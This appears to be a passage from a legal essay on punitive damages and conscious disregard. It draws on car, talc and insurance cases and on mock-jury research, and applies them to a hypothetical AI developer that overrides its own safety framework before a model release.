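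Appeals courts would also review a similar award more closely today. In 2002 the court gave the jury's finding of malice the same deference as any other finding. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that appeals courts must instead ask whether a reasonable jury could have found the disputed fact highly probable, and the California Court of Appeal applied that test in *McNeal*.

### Accepting the risk

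A signed override is good evidence that the company chose to go ahead. The plaintiffs in *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company* (California Court of Appeal, 2006) had something close to a signed override. Benetta Buell-Wilson was driving a 1997 Ford Explorer on a freeway when she swerved to avoid a metal object. The Explorer rolled four and a half times, and its roof came down more than ten inches and severed her spine.

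Ford measured a vehicle's resistance to rolling over with a stability index, the average distance between its left and right wheels divided by the height of its center of gravity. In 1981 the Jeep CJ7, which had a widely reported rollover problem, scored 2.04. Ford's Bronco II scored 1.86 and rolled over at only 30 miles per hour on the company's test track. Ford based the Explorer on the Bronco II. Ford's engineers repeatedly asked to widen the Explorer and lower its center of gravity, but management refused because of the money already invested and the planned release date. Management also rejected the smaller tires the engineers had specified, because larger ones filled a gap in the wheel well and looked more "robust". On the larger P235 tires, the Explorer failed basic stability tests.

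In an internal email, a Ford employee wrote that management knew about the potential risk from the P235 tires and "has accepted risk". The court treated this as a record of Ford's decision. But the preceding sentence in the email is about Ford's lawyers, who feared that the Explorer would be the only vehicle with a significant chance of failing a test by Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, so the "risk" may have been a bad review. The court had other evidence that Ford understood the physical danger, including its track tests and the engineers' requests, so it did not have to rely on one ambiguous word. A plaintiff with an AI developer's signed acceptance of "remaining risk" might have the same problem, and would need to prove that the signer was thinking about injuries rather than publicity or regulators.

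Ford did take one precaution. Instead of using smaller tires, it set the recommended pressure at 26 pounds per square inch, well below the tires' specification of 35. But nobody told the Wilsons, so they didn't know to ask mechanics to keep the pressure down. A developer that uses a weaker safeguard than its framework requires can likewise argue that it was trying to prevent harm. This answers the charge that it deliberately failed to avoid the danger only if the company had reason to believe the weaker safeguard would work, and Larkfield knew that testers had defeated its old filter in nine hours.

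The jury awarded $246 million in punitive damages, again after a nine-to-three vote on Ford's state of mind. The trial judge reduced this to $75 million and the appeals court to $55 million. According to the second *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company* opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court told the state court to reconsider in light of a decision about punishing companies for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The award was still $55 million in 2009, when Ford asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again.

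### Whether reasonable people could differ

Ford argued that reasonable people could disagree about its design decisions, and that California therefore could not punish it for them. The Product Liability Advisory Council (2009), an association of manufacturers, developed this defense in a brief supporting Ford. According to the council, a high center of gravity increases injuries in rollovers, which are rarer and more severe, but a low one increases injuries in head-on collisions. An engineer has to balance these risks, and a jury later sees the person injured by that choice but none of the people it may have saved. The council cited courts that had refused punitive damages partly because experts genuinely disagreed about the design, such as whether leg guards do more harm than good or which metal to use in a gun barrel.

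The California Court of Appeal had already rejected the defense, reasoning that if disagreement among experts were enough, any company could avoid punitive damages by finding an expert to support it. The court declined to follow two Iowa decisions that accepted the defense, and read several of the other cases as treating disagreement as only one factor.

This reasoning is convincing for experts a company hires after an accident. Expert disagreement at the time of the decision matters more, because an executive who relied on honest advice that a product was safe may not have known of any probable danger. The court also refused to make that disagreement an automatic defense. But it noted that the council had cited no evidence that anyone at Ford rejected the stability changes to prevent other injuries, and that nobody claimed a weak roof had safety benefits. An AI developer with evidence of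 a real trade-off could still use it to dispute claims about what its executives believed.

Some overrides may involve such trade-offs. For example, a stricter filter could block a hospital's security staff as well as criminals, and a developer might reasonably think the delay would leave defenders worse off. The council took no position on companies that simply put cost ahead of a known safety risk. Larkfield's reasons for releasing early included a rival's product but no safety benefit, so it would struggle to present its decision as a disagreement about how to protect people.

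### Disputed science

In *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), the California Court of Appeal rejected punitive damages because of scientific uncertainty. Eva Echeverria had used Johnson's Baby Powder for more than 40 years and developed ovarian cancer. In 2017 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $70 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $340 million against Johnson & Johnson and $7 million against the subsidiary that made the powder, according to Legal Newsline. The trial judge overturned the verdict. The appeals court agreed that the parent company was not liable, since it had stopped making the powder in 1967, but thought a jury could find the subsidiary negligent for failing to warn about cancer.

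The court nonetheless refused to restore the punitive award against the subsidiary, which had known for years that its powder might be dangerous. In 1997, a consultant told it that about nine studies had found a statistical association between talc and ovarian cancer, and it responded by attacking the studies. But the science was unsettled. One of Echeverria's own experts, a cancer specialist, had not warned her patients about talc until the lawsuit. Another had chaired an international working group in 2006 that considered the evidence insufficient to show that talc caused ovarian cancer. The subsidiary's criticisms largely matched those of independent bodies, and there was no evidence that it knew anything about the danger that scientists didn't.

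*Echeverria* shows that the same facts can prove negligence without proving conscious disregard. The studies were good enough to show that the risk was likely, so the jury could find that a careful company would have warned its customers. But there was no clear and convincing evidence that the subsidiary's silence was malicious.

Other courts have been less forgiving. In a case brought by 22 women with ovarian cancer or their families, a Missouri appeals court upheld $2.11 billion of a $4.69 billion verdict, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Missouri Appellate Court Finds “Reprehensible” Conduct By J&J in $2.1 Billion Verdict*. The plaintiffs said Johnson & Johnson had failed to warn them that its talc contained asbestos. Horvitz & Levy, a firm that represents defendants, contrasted the decision with *Echeverria* and objected that the opinion mentions no evidence that the company knew contaminated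 talc could cause ovarian cancer.

In 2021, appeals courts upheld punitive damages that trial judges had reduced in two California cases, *Hardeman v. Monsanto* and *Pilliod v. Monsanto*, even though regulators and scientists disagreed about whether Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup causes cancer. The plaintiffs relied partly on evidence of how Monsanto had dealt with the science, including its efforts to influence what others concluded. Scientific disagreement is a better defense for a company that honestly shares other people's doubts than for one that helped create them.

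AI developers would find it harder to rely on *Echeverria* than a talc company would, because much of the best evidence about their models is private. Outside researchers cannot test a model before its release unless the developer lets them, and they rarely see records of attempts to misuse it. The wide disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is in general would be little help to Larkfield, because its own testers had shown that its filter didn't work.

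### When a small chance counts as probable

Suppose a company sells a million heaters. Each has a five-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone, and one in five of those injuries is fatal. The company should expect five serious injuries, one of them fatal. Now suppose an AI developer releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people in a city of a million. The expected number of deaths is again one (0.001 × 1,000).

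| | Heaters | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of death for each person exposed | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one death or serious injury | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The heater figures assume that injuries are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1,000,000. The figures for the AI model include only the catastrophic attack.

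If "probable" means that someone will probably get hurt, the heater company knew of a probable danger and the AI developer didn't. The approach in *Grimshaw*, where the court considered the danger to the public as a whole, favors the developer. The developer would have to make almost 700 equally risky releases before a disaster became more likely than not.

Looking at each person's risk separately would treat the two companies alike, but it would clear both, and Ford would have won *Grimshaw* on that basis.

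A plaintiff's best precedent is *Taylor*, the drunk-driving case, because it implies that "probable" can't always mean more likely than not. But the majority never put a number on the risk, and a court would have to extend *Taylor* considerably to cover a release that the company expected to be harmless 999 times in 1,000.

California's test is based on the probability of harm and doesn't mention its size. It seems strange that a company could therefore risk 1,000 lives and face less punishment than one that sold a slightly faulty heater. The Third Restatement's definition of recklessness works better here because a court compares the risk with the burden of the precaution, so it could consider how many people might die. If a six-week delay would have removed the risk, the developer's refusal to wait could show indifference even if the chance of harm were only 1 in 1,000. A plaintiff would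 therefore probably do better in Hawaiʻi, where recklessness is enough for punitive damages.

In California the plaintiff might do best to focus on lesser harms rather than catastrophe. A model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping to kill 1,000 people may have a much higher chance of helping someone commit a smaller crime. Larkfield's chief executive could have thought a national disaster very unlikely and still expected extortion gangs to use the model against somebody. But the threshold is weaker evidence for this argument. If a framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, overriding it doesn't show what the company believed about an attack on one hospital. The plaintiff would need other records, such as reports of criminals misusing an earlier model.

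Hindsight could also help the plaintiff, whether or not it should. Jurors would hear the case after the attack and would not see the 999 outcomes in which nothing happened. A developer would have to persuade them that its estimate was honest, even though the disaster would make them doubt that it was right.

### Facts that strengthen or weaken the inference

The simplest thing for a jury to consider is probably how far the company fell short of its own standard. If the standard is 200 hours, a filter that lasts 190 suggests a disagreement about margins, but one that lasts nine suggests that the company had no working safeguard. The difficulty of doing better also matters. In *Buell-Wilson*, strengthening the Explorer's roof would have cost about $20 per vehicle, which made it hard to believe that Ford had weighed the danger responsibly. A developer that refused to wait six weeks would look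 worse than one whose only alternative was to abandon the model.

Earlier injuries can make the danger much more concrete. While Ford was developing the Explorer, it had test results and also knew that people were being seriously hurt in Bronco II rollovers. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be proof that criminals had already used a less capable model with the same filter. A long record of safe use would make the danger less concrete, but that record would count for less if the new model was far more capable.

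Concealment often suggests that a company expected trouble. When *Consumer Reports* was preparing a critical article about the Bronco II, a Ford public affairs employee wrote that the company's rollover rate was three times that of a competing Chevrolet, but that "we have clouded their minds". Ford executives later considered launching the Explorer on smaller tires to pass the Consumers Union test, then switching to the larger ones. Whittaker also withheld bad test results, but the California Court of Appeal found no malice. The trouble a company expected may have been a ban or a loss of customers, so concealment helps to prove conscious disregard only when other evidence shows that the company expected injuries.

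A company's conduct after an override can also help show whether it consciously disregarded the danger. After its tests showed that the Bronco's roof failed company standards, Ford reinforced new vehicles but did nothing about the tens of thousands of 1978 and 1979 Broncos already on the road. The California Court of Appeal relied on this when it judged how reprehensible Ford's conduct was. A developer that watched closely for misuse after an override and withdrew its model at the first sign of it would have a much stronger argument that it took the danger seriously.

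Some jurors want written evidence. During the *Romo* deliberations, jurors disagreed about whether malice could be proved without documents. One juror described a dream in which a Bronco kept rolling over and killing children while Ford representatives chanted, "Where's the proof?" The jury asked to rehear part of a Ford witness's testimony before voting nine to three. A signed override might have persuaded the doubters if it had described the danger to passengers as well as the violated standard.

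## Whether a written justification reduces or increases exposure

Most written justifications for an override show both that the company knew about a danger and why it thought the danger acceptable. If a Ford executive had written one for the Bronco's roof, the *Romo* jurors who wanted documents would have learned both. Evidence that Ford knew about the danger would have helped the family, though Ford's reasons for accepting it might have helped the company.

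The argument for writing a justification is that it can help show an executive lacked the awareness of probable harm that conscious disregard requires. If she honestly believed, with good reason, that a safeguard would work, she did not expect harm. A memo from the time may be her best evidence of that belief, because she wrote it before anyone got hurt and before she had a lawsuit to defend. Without it, jurors have to take her word for what she thought years ago.

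But the memo also gives the plaintiff most of the evidence needed. It identifies who made the decision, when, and what danger she considered, so the company cannot argue that nobody noticed. Jurors also read it after the injury, knowing that its reassurances turned out to be wrong.

### Ford's seat belts

Ford's good-faith argument succeeded in a Texas appeals court. In April 1993, a car crossed the median of a road in Dallas County and hit a 1988 Ford Ranger pickup. The crash left Willie Searcy, a 14-year-old passenger, paralyzed and unable to breathe without a ventilator. His family blamed the "tension eliminator", a comfort device that let the shoulder belt hang loose. A jury awarded $30 million in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages.

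Plenty of evidence showed that Ford knew about the slack. According to one company document, 30 to 50 percent of drivers with the device complained of it, and in one survey 55 percent wore their belts with at least three inches of slack. A former Ford safety director estimated that in the worst case the device would increase deaths by 10 percent and serious injuries by 20 percent. The family's expert testified that Ford would not fix a defect if the repair cost more than the lawsuits.

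Chief Justice Cornelius (1996), in *Miles v. Ford Motor Co*, nonetheless called the evidence "barely sufficient" for ordinary negligence and far too weak for malice. Ford had relied on NHTSA studies, which repeatedly found that tension eliminators persuaded more people to wear seat belts without making injuries more frequent or severe. He reasoned that a seller who relies in good faith on the state of the art, and on the responsible agency's conclusion that a product is not unreasonably dangerous, is not consciously indifferent to an extreme risk. He also credited Ford for going to great lengths to weigh the risks and benefits. The Texas definition of malice resembled California's in requiring actual awareness that the conduct would "in reasonable probability" cause death, serious injury or property damage.

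The court ordered a new trial on gross negligence and malice, and in 1998 the Texas Supreme Court sent the whole dispute back because the family had sued in the wrong county. A second jury found no defect in the truck but decided that Ford had been grossly negligent, and awarded almost $2 million in punitive damages. Justice Lang (2004), in *Ford Motor Co. v. Miles*, reversed that judgment too. He reasoned that the jury's answers contradicted each other, because Ford could not have been negligent in designing and making a truck that was not defective. He did not base the reversal on NHTSA's studies.

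Ford had persuaded one appeals court that relying on a regulator was inconsistent with malice, but two juries awarded punitive damages over the same device. A company with a good record of its reasons may therefore benefit from it only after losing at trial.

### The Ivey memo

GM had a much worse experience with a 1973 document in which the engineer Edward Ivey estimated what fuel-fed fires cost per car. Viscusi (2015) reports in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ivey thought at most about 650 to 1,000 people a year died in accidents with such fires, and that he valued each death at $200,000. Ivey concluded that preventing the fires in all accidents would be worth about $2.20 to GM per new car and $2.40 per car already on the road.

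Ivey added that his analysis needed tempering because no carmaker could prevent every fire without a nonflammable fuel, and because a human death "is really beyond value, subjectively". Jurors might see some decency in this, or they might conclude that Ivey knew something was wrong with his calculation and did it anyway.

Plaintiffs used GM's fire analysis in a Georgia case over the death of a man named Moseley. A drunk driver hit Moseley's GM pickup from the side. Moseley survived the impact but died of burns after the fuel tank ruptured. The jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, and jurors who spoke to a reporter kept repeating that "they knew". The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed the judgment in 1994.

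The memo came up again in a Los Angeles trial in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend were severely burned. Their lawyers said GM could have eliminated the danger by moving the fuel tank nine inches farther from the bumper, for $8.59 per car. That was about four times what Ivey had thought it was worth spending. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters. The trial judge cut the punitive award to about $1.09 billion, and the parties later settled.

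Viscusi, an economist who thinks the law should protect companies' risk analyses, argues that GM's mistake was to use the wrong value for a life. Ivey's $200,000 was close to what courts typically awarded a dead person's family, mostly to replace lost income. Regulators instead use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death.

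At the time of the Malibu trial, economists valued a statistical life at around $7 million. Viscusi multiplied that by 55 deaths a year and divided by five million cars, which gives a benefit of $77 per car. Prices nearly quadrupled between 1973 and 2000, which explains some of the gap between $2.20 and $77, but moving the tank would still have been worth it.

This weakens the Malibu verdict as evidence that juries punish companies for writing things down. If Viscusi's arithmetic is right, GM should have moved the tank, and a jury that had never seen the memo might have punished GM for not moving it. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the jury punished GM for the memo or for the tank's location.

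### Viscusi's experiments

An experiment can isolate the effect of a written justification, because the researcher can keep the accident and the design the same and change only what the company wrote. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment in which almost 500 adults eligible for jury service considered a case about a dangerous car. Changing the electrical system would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, but the company did not make the change. Viscusi told all participants that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the design. He gave them standard instructions on punitive damages and asked whether they would award any, and how much.

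One group read that the company had done no analysis, thought the risk was probably not significant, and had one of the best safety records in its class. Other groups read that it had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives. Some of these companies valued a life at $800,000, like the courts, and others at $3 million, like NHTSA. The change cost more than the lives were valued at under either figure, since even at $3 million each, ten lives come to $30 million.

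The company that used NHTSA's figure was not even negligent by a common legal definition. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) gives the formula, which lawyers usually credit to Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the severity of the loss. Here B was $40 million and P × L was $30 million.

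In a follow-up study, Viscusi (2002, in *Punitive Damages*) tested two more versions on 206 people. In one, a staff engineer had done the analysis, but it had not influenced the design. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to reinforce the doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
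|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis with a life valued at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis with a life valued at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, not used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on life, and followed the government's method, received the largest penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, people's tendency to start from a number they have just seen. Jurors who wanted to make the company care more about safety had to name a figure well above $3 million.

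Skipping the analysis did not protect the company either. Since 85 percent wanted to punish it without any analysis, an analysis could not raise that share by much. Viscusi's accounts differ on whether it raised the share at all. In an abstract of the 2000 study he wrote that analysis increased the frequency of punitive awards, but in 2015 he described the frequency as unchanged. The better-supported finding is that a sound analysis made punitive damages larger and no less likely.

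The 76 percent figure is the most encouraging one for a company that wants to explain itself, but the company shouldn't rely on it too much. The 76 and 85 percent figures come from separate samples, and the later sample had about a hundred people, so the nine-point difference could be partly chance.

In the other 2002 experiment, Viscusi gave mock jurors model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards, but the jurors could not or would not follow them. A judge's explanation of the law may therefore not undo jurors' first reaction to a memo.

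### Hindsight and other objections

Viscusi thinks hindsight bias explains part of this hostility. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a case about an escalator's stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability".

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the 2000 study's findings for the sake of argument but doubted that they showed hindsight bias. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so that knowledge could not explain why some groups awarded more than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. The company's reason for not spending the money varied between groups, and MacCoun suggested that jurors may disagree with economists about which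 reasons are blameworthy. This explanation seems more plausible, and it implies that a company's choice of reasons matters a great deal.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticized a different experiment. Reid Hastie and Viscusi had asked people whether it was reckless to keep running trains on track that federal investigators considered dangerous, and told only some of them that an accident had followed. Lempert objected that nobody deliberated, and that discussion might reduce such biases. He also argued that hindsight can make estimates of risk more accurate. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people had a better idea of how dangerous a cold-weather launch was.

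His argument also applies to AI. Suppose a juror thinks the chance of a serious attack in the six weeks after Larkfield's release was either 2 percent or 20 percent, and considers both equally plausible. Once an attack has happened, the juror should be about 91 percent confident in the higher figure (0.20 ÷ 0.22). That is a reasonable conclusion about the danger, but not about what the chief executive believed in March. If she wrote down an honest estimate of 2 percent then, she has some protection against jurors who confuse the actual danger with what she believed about it.

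Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticized a wider body of work, the 2002 book *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* and related articles by Viscusi and its other authors. His main complaint was that the mock trials were short and one-sided. In one study the written case had thirteen sentences, only two of which presented the defendant's side. He called the experiments on deterrence and risk analysis "fourteen-sentence" trials. Real jurors hear witnesses from both sides. They also hear the company's own suggestion for the amount, which other experiments suggest can weaken an anchor.

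It isn't clear which way deliberation would change the results of Viscusi's survey. Feigenson describes a study in the same book that put more than 3,000 people on over 500 mock juries. Of the juries that awarded anything, 27 percent awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favored beforehand. If real juries behave like that, the survey may understate the penalty. Vidmar thought the study's one-sided case could have caused the increase.

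Exxon's funding is another reason for caution. The company paid for research that criticized juries while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert reports that Exxon helped to fund the train experiment. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) acknowledges the company's support for its study of 899 people. According to Feigenson, Exxon also sponsored part of the research in the 2002 book, which covers the finding on cost-benefit analysis, but this doesn't establish that it paid for that experiment. Lempert refused to dismiss the work because of its funding alone, but warned that a company can distort the overall picture by choosing which studies to fund.

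Sunstein and colleagues found that people largely agreed about how outrageous a company's conduct was but not about how many dollars it should pay. This suggests that the percentages in Viscusi's experiments are more reliable than the medians.

Feigenson objects to the standard the researchers used to judge jurors. In another of the book's experiments, 84 percent of people voted for punitive damages against an airline that had declined to make a repair because it would have cost more than the expected accidents. The researchers considered this a mistake because punishing the airline would not deter any conduct that needed to be deterred. Feigenson argues that they ignored retribution, which is another purpose of punitive damages.

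Judges may be easier to persuade than jurors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges were less prone than jurors to mistakes about risk. MacCoun was skeptical of similar comparisons because they tested individual jurors rather than juries.

Viscusi's experiments did not test an override. The carmaker in them had made no promise about electrical systems and broke no rule of its own by leaving the design unchanged. A developer that writes an override memo has already stated what it considers safe enough. Jurors might well be harsher on a company that broke its own commitment. They might also be more lenient if the memo discussed whether a safeguard worked and put no price on human life. The experiments are also more than twenty years old, and Viscusi wrote in 2015 that it was unclear how jurors would react to an analysis using the higher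 value of life that regulators had since adopted.

### Four memos for Larkfield

Suppose that Larkfield's chief executive still releases the model in March, but her memo gives a single reason. The reason could be any of these:

- Another safeguard was just as good.
- The test result was unreliable.
- A competitor had already released a similar model.
- Waiting would cost too much.

**An equivalent safeguard.** She writes that until the new filter is ready, only 40 security companies whose identities Larkfield has checked can use the model. Testers spent 200 hours trying to get access with stolen accounts and failed. This is the best of the four memos for Larkfield. She still broke the framework, which required a filter, but she had evidence that criminals would not get access. If an attacker later succeeded by hacking a customer's laptop, a jury could find that Larkfield's checks were careless,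 but it would struggle to find that she expected the attack.

The test result matters more than the word "equivalent". If the chief executive called the old filter "equivalent" knowing that it had failed in nine hours, the memo would hurt her defense, because jurors could conclude that she understood what the framework required and was pretending to have met it.

In March the model broke into 18 of 20 practice targets. An engineer then discovered that a contractor had left passwords in the files, which made the result unreliable. In a rerun without the passwords, the model broke into two targets, and the chief executive writes that it has not reached the threshold. If she believes this, she hasn't overridden anything. Even if her belief is wrong, a plaintiff would struggle to prove that she knew of a probable danger.

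The memo is much weaker without the rerun. She would have an alarming result, a reason to doubt it and no better result to replace it, which is close to Ford's position when it skipped the Bronco's roof tests. A plaintiff's lawyer would also ask whether Larkfield had ever searched as hard for errors in a test that its model passed. If Larkfield questioned only the results that would delay a release, jurors could infer that it didn't want to know the answer.

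**A competitor's release** can be a safety reason or a business reason for an override. Suppose the chief executive estimates that criminals have a 20 percent chance of seriously disrupting a hospital this spring with the rival's model, and a 21 percent chance once Larkfield's is available too. She could honestly believe that her release adds very little danger. If the framework has an exception clause for this situation and she followed it, that is further evidence of good faith.

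But to make this argument, she must show that she knew criminals were likely to use such models against hospitals. The more convincing her evidence about the rival's model, the more easily the plaintiff can prove that she understood the danger of her own. If she writes only that Larkfield is falling behind, she has recorded a motive but no belief about safety. In *Miles*, evidence that Ford wanted a competitive advantage was not enough to uphold the punitive award, but Ford also had NHTSA's studies. On balance, this memo probably hurts Larkfield unless she carefully compared the two models and their safeguards.

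She writes that waiting six weeks would cost $60 million in sales. She puts the chance of a serious injury at 1.8 percent and the harm at $100 million, so the expected harm is $1.8 million. By these figures, the release passes a cost-benefit test by more than 30 to 1. The carmaker in Viscusi's experiment passed by only 4 to 3, but nothing in his results suggests a wider margin would have protected it.

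An economist might not accept her arithmetic either. If Larkfield's customers buy from a rival during those six weeks, Larkfield loses money but society loses much less, whereas the patients' injuries are a real loss to everyone involved. The $60 million would also give jurors a convenient starting figure. This memo is the most damaging of the four because it records the motive that the jury punished in *Grimshaw*.

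The case would be different if waiting would leave hospitals' own security teams worse off. That situation resembles the version of Viscusi's story that drew the fewest votes for punitive damages, in which the company chose changes that might save more lives.

### Timing, dissent and outside review

A memo is most useful to the company if the chief executive signs it before the release and attaches the evidence she relied on. A memo written after the attack is weak evidence of what she believed in March, and jurors may suspect that her lawyers wrote it. It could help the plaintiff if it shows that she learned what had happened and approved of it.

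A memo can also increase exposure as it ages. GM built the Malibu about six years after Ivey did his calculation, so the plaintiffs could argue that GM had known about the danger all that time. Larkfield's memo justifies a six-week gap. If the new filter is delayed until July and nobody reconsiders the decision, the memo's reasons no longer cover what the company is doing. The same is true if customers report in the first week of April that criminals are getting past the old filter, because the chief executive then knows something she didn't know when she signed.

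Recorded dissent makes awareness easier to prove. If Larkfield's head of testing wrote that the old filter was useless, the chief executive can't say that nobody warned her. Leaving the objection out of the memo would usually be worse, because the plaintiff may find the original email and argue that she hid it. Her best course is to answer the objection with evidence, for example by having the testers try again after engineers repair the weakness the testers had exploited. Filing the objection unread is the least defensible choice. In Viscusi's sequel, mock jurors gave a higher median award against the company that ignored its engineer's analysis than against the one that had no analysis.

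Outside review can help a company a great deal if the reviewer examines the product itself. In *Miles*, the regulator had studied the device and found no increase in injuries. The company in Viscusi's experiment used the regulator's value for a life but drew its own conclusion, which did not help it. Larkfield would therefore benefit more from independent testers who found the old filter good enough than from a consultant who approved its method of assessing risk. The testers would need full access to the model and no stake in the release.

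Larkfield already had outside testers, and they defeated the filter in nine hours. Hiring them made the chief executive's position worse unless she had a good reason to think they were mistaken.

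## The link to the injury and the size of a punitive award

A court may punish a company only for the conduct that injured the plaintiff. A patient hurt in the attack on the hospital could therefore prove that Larkfield's chief executive consciously disregarded the danger and still recover only compensatory damages, if that disregard did not lead to the injury. Even when the plaintiff proves that it did, the Constitution and some state laws limit the size of the punitive award.

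The leading case on the link to the injury concerns an insurer. In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane road in Utah. An oncoming driver swerved to avoid him and died in the resulting crash, which left another driver permanently disabled. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell et al* (2003), State Farm declined to settle for the $50,000 limit of Campbell's policy and assured him and his wife that their assets were safe. They lost at trial, and the judgment was for $185,849. State Farm's lawyer told them they might want to put up for-sale signs. The company eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, fraud and emotional distress.

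At trial, the Campbells' lawyers introduced evidence about State Farm's business practices over 20 years and in many states, most of it unrelated to claims like theirs. The Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, partly because the Utah courts had punished conduct that "bore no relation to the Campbells' harm". Other misconduct must be similar to count, though it need not be identical. This rule comes from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, so it applies in every state.

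### Three injuries after one override

To obey its framework, Larkfield would have had to wait six weeks for the new filter. A patient injured in April could therefore argue that causation is simple, because without the March release the gang would have had no Larkfield model to use. Courts tend to be wary of such arguments. For example, a falling tree might hit a speeding car that it would have missed at the legal speed, but speeding doesn't make trees fall, and speed limits exist to prevent collisions. Similarly, the purpose of waiting was to have the filter in place, so a court would probably ask what the filter would have done.

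**The filter would have stopped the attack.** In May, Larkfield runs the gang's logged requests through the finished filter, which blocks every one. In that case, the override led to exactly the harm that the framework's requirement was meant to prevent. Larkfield could still argue that the gang would otherwise have used the rival's model. If the chief executive was right that her release raised the chance of an attack from 20 to 21 percent, the release would account for only about 1 in 21 attacks. But that figure is an average, and logs showing that the gang came to Larkfield after the rival's model had refused to help would be much better evidence about this attack.

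**The filter might have stopped the gang.** The gang spent weeks rewording its requests, and in tests the new filter stops about seven in ten attempts of that kind. That makes it more likely than not that the filter would have worked, so a jury could award compensation. Punitive damages are harder to win, because the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the harm resulted from the fraud, malice or gross negligence. A juror who thinks this 70 percent likely may not have the required "firm belief or conviction". California's section 3294 applies the higher standard to malice but doesn't expressly extend it to causation, so the patient might have a better chance of punitive damages there. If the filter stopped only three in ten attempts, she would probably lose her claim for compensation too.

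**The filter dealt with a different risk.** A hospital pharmacist asks the model to convert a drug dose, and it puts the decimal point in the wrong place. The filter looks for hacking requests and would have let this one through, so waiting until May would have spared the patient only by coincidence. The patient may recover compensation if Larkfield was careless about medical errors. But under *State Farm*, jurors can't punish a company "for being an unsavory individual or business", so they couldn't punish Larkfield just because the override memo suggests it doesn't care about safety in general. To win punitive damages, the patient would need evidence that Larkfield's managers knew about dosing errors.

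Some injuries would be hard to classify. If the gang used the model to write emails that tricked a nurse into revealing her password, Larkfield could argue that its threshold covered only the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The patient could reply that the framework was about hacking, and that much hacking starts with stolen passwords. If a company describes the danger behind a threshold more narrowly, overriding that threshold can support punitive damages for fewer injuries.

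Texas law might rule out punitive damages even if the filter would have stopped the attack. A court there may not award them "because of the criminal act of another", with narrow exceptions such as crimes by the defendant's own employees. Larkfield's best defense in Texas would be that a gang committed the crime. The patient would have to argue that she wanted Larkfield punished for its own act, the release. If the model had broken into the hospital without anyone's instructions, there might be no other criminal, and the rule would be less likely to apply.

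Texas also requires a unanimous jury for punitive damages. Ford would have avoided them under that rule in both *Romo* and *Buell-Wilson*, where the juries split nine to three. Texas is more favorable to plaintiffs than California in one respect, because its definition of gross negligence takes account of both the probability and the magnitude of the potential harm. A plaintiff could therefore rely on a small chance of a very large disaster, as long as the company was actually aware of that risk.

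### How an override affects the amount

The modern limits on the size of punitive awards began with a case about a repainted car. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, paid about $40,750 for a new BMW in 1990 and learned nine months later that someone had repainted it before the sale. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs that cost 3 percent of a car's price or less, and this one had cost $601. A jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. He had suggested the punitive figure because BMW had sold about 1,000 repainted cars nationwide.

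Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, which was still 500 times the compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the majority held that this was unconstitutional and gave courts three "guideposts" for reviewing such awards:

- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff
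- how it compares with the civil penalties for similar misconduct

BMW had set its own 3 percent limit and kept to it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the limit matched the strictest state disclosure law and found no evidence that BMW had set it in bad faith. Larkfield could make a similar argument if it had properly used an exception clause with a sensible basis, but not if it had ignored its own limit.

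In *State Farm*, the court listed five factors that bear on reprehensibility: whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant showed indifference to other people's health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the defendant acted repeatedly, and whether the harm came from malice, trickery or deceit rather than an accident. The hospital patients' injuries are physical, and the memo is direct evidence of how the chief executive thought about their safety. A plaintiff can therefore use the memo first to prove malice and then to justify a larger award.

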